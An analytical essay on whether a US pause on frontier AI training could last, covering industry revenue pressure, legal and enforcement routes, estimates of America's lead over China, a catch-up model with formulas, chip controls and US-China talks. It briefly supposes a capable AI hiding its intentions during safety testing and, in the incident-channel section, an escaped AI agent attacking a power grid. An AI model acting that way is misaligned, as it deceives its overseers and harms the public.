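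Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.8 billion, according to TheZvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. OpenAI told investors in October that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, although Axios had already put it near $70 billion in September.

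A pause that let companies keep selling existing models would not stop this revenue. It might improve profits for a while, because the companies would spend less on training. But shareholders would still lose a great deal, because the pause would prohibit the AI research they are paying for. Investors value Anthropic at $1.75 trillion, about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if they expect much more growth. As TheZvi reads the prospectus, Anthropic presents automated AI research as central to its business and warns that it will fall behind its rivals without it.

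Anthropic's suppliers would also have a lot to lose. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts the company's computing commitments at nearly $900 billion, while TheZvi puts them at roughly $800 billion. Either figure is at least a decade of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that one set of contracts, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. That is more than half of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter. During a pause the company could use the chips to serve customers, but it signed the contracts expecting demand to grow, and demand might grow more slowly without better models.

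The losses would spread well beyond the AI companies. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the investors who put $26 billion into Anthropic alongside the public offering. The analytics firm Intropic expects index funds to buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year, which would give many people with ordinary retirement savings a small stake in the company. Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion in new equity, and SpaceX has a $40 billion deal with the investment firm Apollo to lease chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. If a pause reduced demand for computing, lenders and landlords would join the companies in asking Washington to end it.

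A pause would affect every large AI company at once, and Trump would hear from all of them.

Commercial pressure against a pause might be weaker after a market crash. Investors had valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October, but discussed valuations of $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on November 5. If markets fell much further, companies might welcome a rule that let all of them spend less. But if the crash came after a pause began, people would blame the pause.

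### Who could end it?

Repealing a pause would require the same votes as passing one, so 41 senators could block repeal with a filibuster even after their party lost the White House and the House. A Senate majority could abolish the filibuster, though neither party has done that for ordinary legislation.

A president who disliked an AI pause could try the easier option of not enforcing it, as Trump did with the TikTok law. Congress passed that law in 2024 to ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Trump then repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it while he arranged a sale.

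Harsh penalties offer some protection against a government that refuses to enforce a pause. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores for several weeks in 2025, until the administration assured them that they would not face penalties. An AI executive would need more assurance than that, because federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, and someone who broke the pause on one president's promise could face prison under the next. The 20-year maximum sentence in the Sanders-Casar bill might therefore deter companies even while the government refused to enforce the pause.

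Companies would also go to court. They could argue that the definitions are too vague for a criminal law, that training a model is protected speech, or that the government had taken their property without paying. Against the last claim, the government could defend a temporary pause by citing a 2002 Supreme Court ruling that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation. AI companies could still win on other grounds, and a judge might suspend the law during the case. Several months of unrestricted training could defeat much of the law's purpose.

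Regulators could weaken a pause without anyone repealing it. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, they could do this when they adjust the compute threshold each year or when they write the rules that apply after the pause. They would depend on the AI companies for information, and many of their best-qualified recruits would come from the industry or hope to work there later.

Anthropic's record gives some reason to worry. Common Dreams reports that Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal think tank, points out that the only federal bill the company has supported would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei now says he will make strong legislation one of his top priorities. He favors case-by-case approval of models, which Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project fear would let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". Their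 objection applies equally to the approval system that would follow a pause.

States could keep some restrictions in place if the federal government abandoned a pause. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and the industry has struggled to stop state regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). But state laws could not replace a national pause, because a company could move its training to a state with looser rules.

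### Would it collapse or become permanent?

Everything above suggests that a pause would be short, but in the 2023 debate Matthew Barnett worried that it would never end. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose restrictions on advanced AI that delay its spread by more than ten years and have no fixed end date. That range includes bans that lawmakers intend to be long from the start, so it is not an estimate of how often a temporary pause would become permanent.

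Germany's nuclear moratorium is a good example of a temporary measure that became permanent. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government ordered a three-month moratorium, which became part of a complete phase-out. The last reactors closed in 2023. The power companies had a lot of money at stake and still lost, which shows that commercial pressure does not always win. The government did later agree to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation.

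But Germany had already legislated a nuclear phase-out in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only months before the accident. The moratorium returned the country to a policy that a large, well-organized movement had wanted for decades. Campaigners against frontier AI don't have a comparable movement yet, though the November elections suggest they could find allies quickly.

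The other lasting bans Barnett lists, on human cloning, editing inheritable genes and nuclear tests above ground, cost industry very little. He also lists moratoria that ended once researchers had rules for resuming the work. Researchers paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 and resumed them after agreeing on safety guidelines. The US government stopped funding certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous in 2014 and lifted the pause three years later, after writing a review process.

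The strongest part of Barnett's case about AI is that a temporary pause could be hard to end. If companies must prove that a new system is safe, and a capable system might hide its intentions during testing, no company may ever be able to meet the standard. A growing compute overhang would also make lifting the pause look more dangerous every year. Officials would then have good reasons to extend it, even if they had never wanted a permanent ban.

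Collapse looks like the greater danger in the first year or two, especially under a president who opposes the pause. The companies would still have their research teams and their money, and would lobby hard to restart. If the pause lasted five years, they would have lost some of those researchers and found other uses for the chips. A new department would also have staff whose jobs depended on the restrictions. By then Barnett's prediction would be more plausible than collapse.

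### Expiry dates, sales and renewal votes

A pause with an expiry date ends unless its supporters win a vote in Congress to extend it, while a pause without one continues until its opponents win a vote to repeal it. An expiry date therefore protects against an indefinite ban but makes the pause more likely to collapse.

Congress let the federal ban on assault weapons expire in 2004, ten years after it passed. The surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act also had expiry dates, but Congress kept renewing the main ones until 2020. The security agencies used those powers and fought to keep them, while the gun ban had well-organized opponents and no agency that depended on it. An AI pause would at first resemble the gun ban more closely.

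Renewal would also depend on when the pause expires. If Congress somehow enacted a one-year pause in spring 2027, Trump would decide whether to sign the renewal. A two-year pause would expire in spring 2029, under his successor. Lawmakers could write the original law so that a renewal needs only a simple majority in the Senate, which would remove the filibuster as an obstacle but leave the president's veto.

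A pause costs much less if companies can keep selling their existing models, so it is less likely to collapse. But those sales also keep millions of people using AI, many of whom would eventually want better models. A less obvious risk is that a leading company with good revenue and low research costs might lobby to keep the pause, because it prevents start-ups from training a better model. Congress could reduce this incentive by making the companies share safety research or by taxing their extra profits.

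The conditions for restarting may matter most. A pause that required proof of safety could easily last forever, and one that ended on a fixed date would ignore whatever researchers had learned. Congress could instead name the tests and security measures it wants and require a vote when an independent panel reports on them. The Sanders-Casar bill avoids the proof-of-safety problem at first, because its pause ends when the new department is ready. But if the department then approved nothing, companies still could not release a new frontier model.

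## How long could a paused country stay ahead?

Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's September 2026 warning that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if America slows down by more. On that view, a six-month lead allows a six-month pause. The limit is probably longer, because Chinese companies get some of their speed by learning from American models, and a pause would give them no new ones to learn from. How much longer depends on how much they copy, which nobody has measured well.

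### Estimates of the American lead

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, to estimate how many months Chinese models trail American ones. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 with American models on nine benchmarks, from mathematics to software engineering. The UK AI Security Institute, whose estimate is reported by The Decoder, tests how well models carry out cyberattacks. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (December 2026) draws on dozens of tests. The AI Futures Project and Amodei offer overall judgments. Amodei's comes from his November essay, as reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

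| Estimate | Lead in months | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Best American and Chinese models, general index |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | 4 on average | Best closed and open-weight models from any country |
| CAISI | About 8 | Leading American models and DeepSeek V4 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 | Frontier and open-weight models, cyber tasks only |
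| 80,000 Hours | 6.5 | Best American and Chinese models |
| AI Futures Project | 4 to 8 | Judgment of the overall lead |
| Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 | Judgment of the overall lead |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Most Chinese companies release their best models with open weights, so the lag of open-weight models is a reasonable estimate of China's lag, but it would miss a stronger Chinese model that its developer kept private. Amodei's range is an upper limit, so it fits the other estimates better than it first appears to.

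The lowest estimates of the U.S. lead date from July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding, which builds the part of a website that users see. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the gap at a couple of weeks and cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who argued that China had caught up.

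Counting from release dates gives a figure like that. K3 came out 49 days after Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which it beat in a general ranking, and seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* But companies often finish a model well before they release it, and K3 was much weaker in other subjects. It scored only about 39% on very hard mathematics problems, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American testers found it significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. TheZvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months behind and more likely six.

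Percentages can also mislead, because a small difference in scores can still take months to close. Stanford's AI Index said the gap had "effectively closed", and Business Today (2026) reported that Anthropic's best model led by 2.7% in March. That figure is a difference in scores on a ranking based on users' preferences.

China is still behind in newer estimates. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published in late November, Ahmed (2026) put the gap at three to six months and warned that it could grow to nine. He also cited Epoch figures that place GLM-5.3, a leading Chinese model, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

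Six months is a reasonable working estimate of America's lead over China in released models. American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the full lead is probably longer, unless Chinese companies are holding back just as much.

A month of lead may also be worth more than it used to be. METR investigated how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to TheZvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. If that is right, a follower still working at the old pace would need about a year to match six months of progress at the current pace.

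### Why catching up can take longer than the lead

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) derives a formula for how long a paused country could stay ahead. Gan assumes that a follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability, a, every month. It also learns from the leader through publications, copying or theft, and this diffusion closes a fixed share, d, of the remaining gap every month. When the gap is G, the follower advances by a + dG per month.

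Suppose the leader stops when the gap is G₀. From then on the gap shrinks at the follower's speed:

dG/dt = −(a + d × G)

Solving this equation gives the gap after t months:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/d) × e^(−d × t) − a/d

The follower draws level at the time T when the gap reaches zero, which means that e^(d × T) = 1 + d × G₀/a. The last term is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If we call this ratio u and take logarithms, we get

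T = ln(1 + u)/d

To compare the catch-up time with the lead, Gan assumes that the follower was keeping pace before the halt. The lead is then the gap divided by the follower's speed, or G₀/(a + d × G₀), and the catch-up time is (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u times as long as the lead. For a lead of six months, this gives:

| Ratio u | Share of the follower's progress from diffusion | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
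| 0 | 0% | 6 months |
| 1.4 | 58% | 9 months |
| 3.9 | 80% | 12 months |

A follower that copies nothing needs exactly the length of the lead to catch up. One that relies heavily on copying gains quickly at first, then slows down because there is less left to copy and its own research is slow. At u = 3.9, it closes the first half of the gap in just under four months and the second half in more than eight.

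The 12-month figure is the AI Futures Project's judgment that China would need "approximately a year" to catch up if America halted. Gan's model does not confirm it, because he chose his inputs to produce that result. His formula only shows how much of China's progress must come from diffusion if the estimate is right. That share is 94% with a four-month lead, about 80% with a six-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead.

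The catch-up time varies widely under other plausible inputs. It is only six months with a four-month lead and 58% diffusion, but 16 months with an eight-month lead and 80% diffusion.

The formula also assumes that the follower's own research never speeds up, although Chinese companies will get more chips and better AI assistants. Gan's fuller model allows for both, but he fits it to a 12-month catch-up time too. In this model, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first and closes 10.6% of the gap each month. If he lowers diffusion's share to 41% and keeps the six-month lead, the catch-up time falls to 7.6 months.

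A follower that overtakes a paused leader may still lose the race to more advanced AI. In one run of Gan's fuller model, the leader stops for 36 months and the follower overtakes it, yet the leader is still the first to reach AI that dominates top human experts, in month 39.6. Once ahead, the follower has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13% of the leader's full speed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, TheZvi similarly doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. American companies could also download and study any Chinese models released openly. But a government might not accept even a temporary Chinese lead, since China could do a lot of damage in a few months with the best cyberattack model.

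### How much do Chinese companies copy?

The most specific accusations concern distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder reported that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If the numbers are right, the copying was systematic. But they don't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting its Chinese rivals. *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published by ChinAI, accuses the company of ignoring evidence that contradicts its beliefs about China.

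The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that America's roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute would give it a lead of about 13 months without distillation, as reported in *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026). Distillation would cut that lead by about half, to 6.5 months.

This estimate gives a rough check on the one-year figure. If America stops while China's computing keeps growing at its usual rate, and Chinese companies keep all their gains from distillation so far, they might need about 6.5 months to close the remaining gap. If those gains are worth little without new outputs to copy, the companies would have to rely on their own computing and might reach the same level about 13 months after the Americans. One year is near the top of that range.

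Chinese companies also do original work. DeepSeek became famous for getting more out of fewer chips, and more than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degrees in China, according to 80,000 Hours. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with dozens of capable Chinese companies. So even if American companies blocked a few of the worst offenders from using their models, many others could continue.

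mtslive's *America First* takes the dependence argument furthest. If Chinese progress follows American progress, slowing American models might slow both countries, and no treaty would be necessary. The author admits that this is speculation, that the evidence is mostly "a few interesting tweets", and that American labs have themselves adopted techniques from Chinese ones. He proposes measuring how much of each foreign model's ability comes from the public capabilities of American models. A government considering a pause would badly need that number, because it could change the available time by months.

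Distillation is only one kind of diffusion. An AI Futures Project essay says that AI companies constantly steal from one another, and that they can learn a lot from talking to a rival's model, reading its documentation or hiring its researchers. It attributes the gap of no more than about a year between all the big companies in both countries to this diffusion. Together with distillation, these channels could well supply more than half of China's progress, though I know of no direct evidence that they supply 80%.

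### Chips and rented computing

Chips matter most late in the catch-up, when the follower has little left to copy and depends on its own research. In Gan's fuller model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, even without copying anything.

Anthropic says export controls have preserved much of America's advantage in computing. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic says Chinese companies get around the controls by smuggling chips and by using American ones in foreign data centers. Heffernan reports that critics accuse Moonshot of training partly on restricted chips in Thailand, and that China's embassy called the claim "entirely unfounded". Renting chips abroad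 is especially hard to police because the chips never enter China.

Recent restrictions may be working. The gap may have grown to nine months, which Ahmed attributes partly to closed loopholes for renting chips abroad and partly to better defenses against distillation. He also reports delays at Zhipu, the company behind GLM. Huawei's domestic chips could eventually replace some of the lost supply.

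Gan estimated how much such measures would add to a 12-month catch-up time:

| Change | New catch-up time |
|---|---|
| Halve the growth of the follower's research capacity | 13.3 months |
| Cut the speed of its own research by 25% | 13.5 months |
| Halve diffusion | 14.9 months |

These results do not prove that better security is worth more than chip controls, because the changes differ in size and Gan doesn't account for their cost or feasibility. In his simpler model, with a six-month lead and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10% cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months. None of the three changes adds as much as three months, and halving diffusion would be very difficult.

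Anthropic is more optimistic. The Decoder reports that it thinks America could have a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if Washington closed the loopholes in chip exports and cloud access and cracked down on distillation. The Institute for Progress's estimate implies a lead of 13 months with no distillation, which supports only the bottom of that range. A 24-month lead would also require a much larger advantage in computing. That may be hard to get by spending alone, because the big Chinese technology companies spend far less than the American ones but are increasing their investment about as fast.

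Amodei wants to widen America's lead before relying on it. In an older interview with ChinaTalk, he imagined a two-year lead, six months of which America might use for safety work. He now supports three bills on chips, which TheZvi lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. He also believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Even by the AI Futures Project's estimate, a complete American halt would add only about one year.

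Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. Her worry is justified, especially when people propose to widen the lead by automating AI research faster, which would bring forward the danger that a pause is meant to postpone. A government could avoid putting off a pause indefinitely by deciding how many months of safety work it wants and then checking whether rivals would need at least that long to catch up.

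A pause could also weaken the export controls. If American AI companies bought fewer chips for training, manufacturers would have a stronger reason to lobby for sales to China. It would be safer to tighten the controls before a pause than during one.

### Stolen models

In Gan's formula, diffusion is gradual, but a spy could close the gap in a day by copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. China would then need only enough chips to run it. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to protect their models against a determined government. Racing ahead could therefore give China superhuman AI almost as soon as America has it.

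The group therefore argues that pausing while improving security could produce a larger lead later. If American companies race for a year and Chinese spies then steal the best model, the year's work gains America no lead. If the companies had instead spent six months securing their systems, China would have closed much of the existing gap, but it would have had to match whatever they built afterward by means slower than theft.

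The argument depends on whether six months, or even a year, is enough time to secure a model against a government's spies. If it isn't, a pause gives them more time to steal a model that is no longer improving, and America loses part of its lead for nothing. Strict security also has a drawback, since the AI Futures Project expects many researchers to quit if a company isolates them on a military base and takes away their phones. A pause is a better time than most to introduce such rules, because slower capabilities research would matter less. Anthropic's November delay will be a small test, since Freedom Bunker reports that one of its purposes is to secure the next model's weights before training begins.

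### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that slows down keeps adding to the gap while the follower closes it. In Gan's simpler model, if the leader moves at a steady speed v, the gap changes by v − a − d × G each month and settles at

G = (v − a)/d

If v is at least as high as a, the speed of the follower's own research, the follower never overtakes the leader. If v is lower, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader reaches its goal first.

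In the example with a six-month lead and u = 3.9, the follower's own research runs at about 20% of the leader's normal speed, so the leader could slow down by almost 80% and stay barely ahead. But slowing down first would shorten the time it could later spend fully paused. At half speed, the gap would shrink to a little over two months of normal progress. If the leader then stopped completely, it could stay ahead for less than seven months instead of 12.

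The minimum speed looks lower still in Gan's fuller model, where the follower's research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed. Because he assumes that quadrupling research computing only doubles the speed of progress, the leader can stay ahead by using 0.86% of its computing for capabilities research, compared with 50% at full speed. If the leader uses 0.5% for capabilities and another 25% for safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The AI Futures Project's minimum shares leave 5% for capabilities, well above the 0.86% needed, but the leader's catch-up time would still fall as low as 4.5 months.

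A rule can raise the total risk of catastrophe even if the country that adopts it stays ahead. Gan tested two proposals from the AI Futures Project, a monthly risk ceiling and a rule that lets companies use only older models for AI research. He used the group's illustrative 75% risk of catastrophe for an American takeoff at full speed. If China is ignored, the ceiling lowers that risk to 65% and the rule on older models lowers it to 68%. But if China races on, the combined risk from both countries is 97% with the ceiling and 87% with the rule on older models, compared with 80% with neither.

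This happens because both rules slow America mainly near the end, when its systems are most capable and each month is most dangerous. China then has time to catch up, and the two countries run very dangerous systems at once. The minimum shares spread the delay more evenly, and the combined risk falls to 41%. This counts against the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down late, which makes more sense if China slows down too.

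Gan's result depends heavily on the assumption that the danger from both countries ends as soon as either completes its takeoff, perhaps because the winner can defend against the other's AI. Under that assumption, slowing America near the end prolongs the danger from both. If each country instead remains dangerous until it completes its own takeoff, the combined risk is 99% in an unrestricted race, 99% with the ceiling and 97% with the rule on older models. Neither rule then increases the risk, but neither reduces it much, and even the minimum shares leave it at 86%.

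## Would other countries follow the first to stop?

A country that stops first loses much less if its rival soon stops too. Governments have sometimes matched a rival's restraint, usually when they had little to gain from continuing and could see that the rival had stopped. Frontier AI meets neither condition well. China's government says it wants to cooperate on AI safety, but it has made no public offer to slow its own companies, and it objects strongly when America tries to slow them.

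### Why a rival might stop too

Chinese leaders may be rushing to develop better AI partly because they fear what America could do with a decisive lead. An American halt would reduce that fear, so they might rush less. It would not affect their other big reason for wanting better AI, which is economic growth.

If China stopped first and could prove it, Guthrie, Johnson and other American opponents of a moratorium would lose their main argument. But other Americans would see their best chance yet to get far ahead, and Trump would presumably keep encouraging superintelligence. An American halt would probably divide Chinese officials in a similar way, though outsiders would hear less of the debate.

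A halt could also convince a rival that the technology is dangerous. American AI executives have warned of catastrophe for years while building faster, so a Chinese official could reasonably dismiss the warnings as marketing. The warnings would be harder to dismiss if the US government gave up hundreds of billions of dollars because of them. Even then, the official might suspect that American companies had run out of money or were carrying on in secret. The US government could make the danger more believable by publishing the test results and incident reports that led to its decision.

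The first country to stop has to write rules and train auditors, and other governments can copy what works. The AI Futures Project considers its domestic options promising for an international arrangement too. Even modest cooperation requires some domestic rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that two governments can't warn each other about serious AI incidents until each requires its own companies to report them. Having rules to copy saves time for a government that already wants to stop, but it doesn't give a reluctant government a reason to do so.

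America could persuade its allies to join a pause much more easily than it could persuade China. Few companies outside the two countries train models near the frontier, and those that do mostly need American-designed chips. After Washington restricted sales of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, the Netherlands and Japan announced similar controls within six months, although both have manufacturers that stood to lose business. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also lists coordination among democracies before coordination with authoritarian governments, though he does not insist on that order. A pause that covered the allies would leave China free to continue, but it would rule out many of the places an American company might move to.

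### Why a rival might carry on

The obvious reason for other countries not to follow is the chance to overtake the one that stopped. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, says China is close enough behind America to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. A lead of about six months may be the worst size for an agreement, because Chinese leaders would resent freezing a gap that large but can still hope to close it.

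A country that has already stopped also has less to bargain with, because it can no longer offer to stop. Supporters of this argument can point to the Cold War dispute over missiles in Europe. In 1979 NATO said it would deploy new missiles there unless the Soviet Union agreed to limits. It began deploying them in 1983, and in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their missiles of that class. The Soviet Union might never have given up its missiles if NATO had renounced new ones at the start.

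But a paused country can still offer to stay paused if it is able to restart. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States set a limit on risk that it could achieve alone, then tighten it if China regulates similarly and relax it if China speeds up. The threat to restart would be credible only while companies kept their research teams and chips. It would be more credible if the law specified when the pause would lapse, since Congress might take months to agree on a repeal.

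### Would companies and researchers leave?

Nora Belrose's prediction that research would move abroad is more plausible for researchers than for companies. A frontier company needs huge data centers and cannot quickly find the electricity for them elsewhere, while a researcher needs only a job offer. When President George W. Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher in the field, moved from California to Cambridge in England. No mass departure followed, partly because scientists who stayed could seek private and, later, state money. A pause enforced with prison terms would give AI researchers no such alternative at home, so more of them might leave.

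AI developers who moved abroad to avoid a pause would still need chips. The United States can refuse to sell them chips, and it can also restrict what Americans do abroad. The October 2022 rules barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without a license, and some American engineers stopped work there almost immediately. A pause law could similarly restrict Americans from helping to train AI abroad. It would be less effective at stopping foreign researchers, who could go home, and many of the best people in American labs come from China.

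Current chip rules would let American companies move training overseas if a pause covered only their work at home. In November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but it exempted companies headquartered in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to keep chips away from Chinese companies. But during such a pause, an American company could use it to equip a data center in Malaysia and train there.

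Chinese companies would find it harder to leave if their own government stopped frontier AI development. Since December 1 they have had to report outbound investments at least 10 working days in advance, and officials can review the investments for national security risks, as WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports.

### What does China want?

China already regulates AI more strictly than America does, but mostly once the public can use it. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have been responsible for what it produces, and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment. The rules exempt systems that companies develop but don't offer to the public, so they do not limit how large a model a company may train or how it uses the model internally.

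China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for the adoption of AI devices and agents to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A pause on training that still allowed inference would not prevent this, because businesses could spend years finding uses for the models they already have. Such a pause would therefore hurt China less than it first appears, though Chinese leaders would still have to accept older models.

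Some prominent Chinese scientists want firm limits on AI. In Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, signed a joint statement with Western researchers saying that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. A government that enforced this strictly would already be restricting recursive self-improvement.

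Official statements are vaguer. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that when Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, he called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Almost any government could agree to that while still developing AI as fast as possible. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that China has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. Companies could still build such tools under these controls, but could not send them abroad.

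The Chinese government is much more specific about what it opposes. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it rejected exclusive groups of countries that obstruct other countries' AI development. On December 1, 2026, the commerce ministry described American restrictions on overseas computing as an attempt to suppress Chinese AI (Global Times' *China firmly opposes US ‘business risk advisory’*). Chinese leaders have also warned of "new historical injustices" in AI, which mtslive cites as a likely obstacle to a treaty.

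These complaints are about American restrictions, and China has not said how it would respond to a pause that applied equally to both countries. But if both stopped today, Chinese companies would stay in second place, and with export controls still in force they would have less computing power when the pause ended. China refused a similar offer in 1963. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground, and the Chinese government called their treaty a fraud that would protect the three countries' monopoly. China tested its first bomb the next year.

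The experts whom Global Times quotes add little to this. One of them, He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, says the United States must take concrete steps to undo the harm its latest restrictions have done to relations. Global Times is a state-run newspaper, so its choice of experts shows what the government wants foreigners to hear but is weak evidence of what officials would accept in private.

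### What has the US-China dialogue produced?

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). After the Trump-Xi summit later that month, they announced that they would meet again and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. In the passages that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, both governments say they will discuss risks and benefits, but neither mentions slowing development.

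Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the US-China AI dialogue, said on November 10 that he expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The dialogue was scheduled for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue begins"), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News.

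It is unclear whether that session took place. In early December, China's commerce and foreign ministries attacked the American chip rules, and press reports of their statements do not mention a meeting on AI.

The presidents did discuss AI in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, but neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor it. China's foreign ministry did not mention limits on military systems in its account, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, according to the same Czech report, Xi and President Biden made a narrower promise to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands.

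The incident channel is also unfinished. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). But if an escaped American AI agent broke into a Chinese power grid, a working channel could help Washington explain quickly that it had not ordered an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two countries would concentrate on cases of serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

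None of this is close to a mutual pause. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Xi risked very little by sounding cooperative, since he knew Trump would not ask him to stop. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be near the limit of what the relationship allows.

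One advantage of holding the dialogue within the trade talks is that Bessent and his counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, have the authority to make deals. But a trade dispute could also end the AI talks. The current trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. In late November the Trump administration announced plans for new 20% tariffs on Chinese goods, and China then placed export controls on some advanced robots, as The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms* reports.

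### Do export controls help or hinder a bargain?

Export controls buy time and also give America something to trade. Gulf News reports that the November rules have slowed the development of some Chinese models, and a company that cannot get enough chips has less to lose from a pause.

China's government called the rules "economic coercion" and threatened countermeasures. But three days after Commerce announced them on November 16, Xi still met Trump and called for cooperation on AI safety. Disputes over chips evidently do not prevent talks about testing and accidents. A pause would require much more of China, and Chinese negotiators would almost certainly want to negotiate over the chip controls as well.

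It is hard to know what America should offer China. The most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with an export license is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent told CNBC that they had ordered very few. Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. China may not be interested in old chips. It would be very interested in the best ones, but they would also help it train secretly during the pause or race ahead afterward.

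The inference-only chips that Fithian and Holliday propose could solve part of this problem if manufacturers can make them hard to convert for training. China could then use AI more widely without getting much better at training it. America could also offer something unrelated to computing, such as lower tariffs or an end to its sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups.

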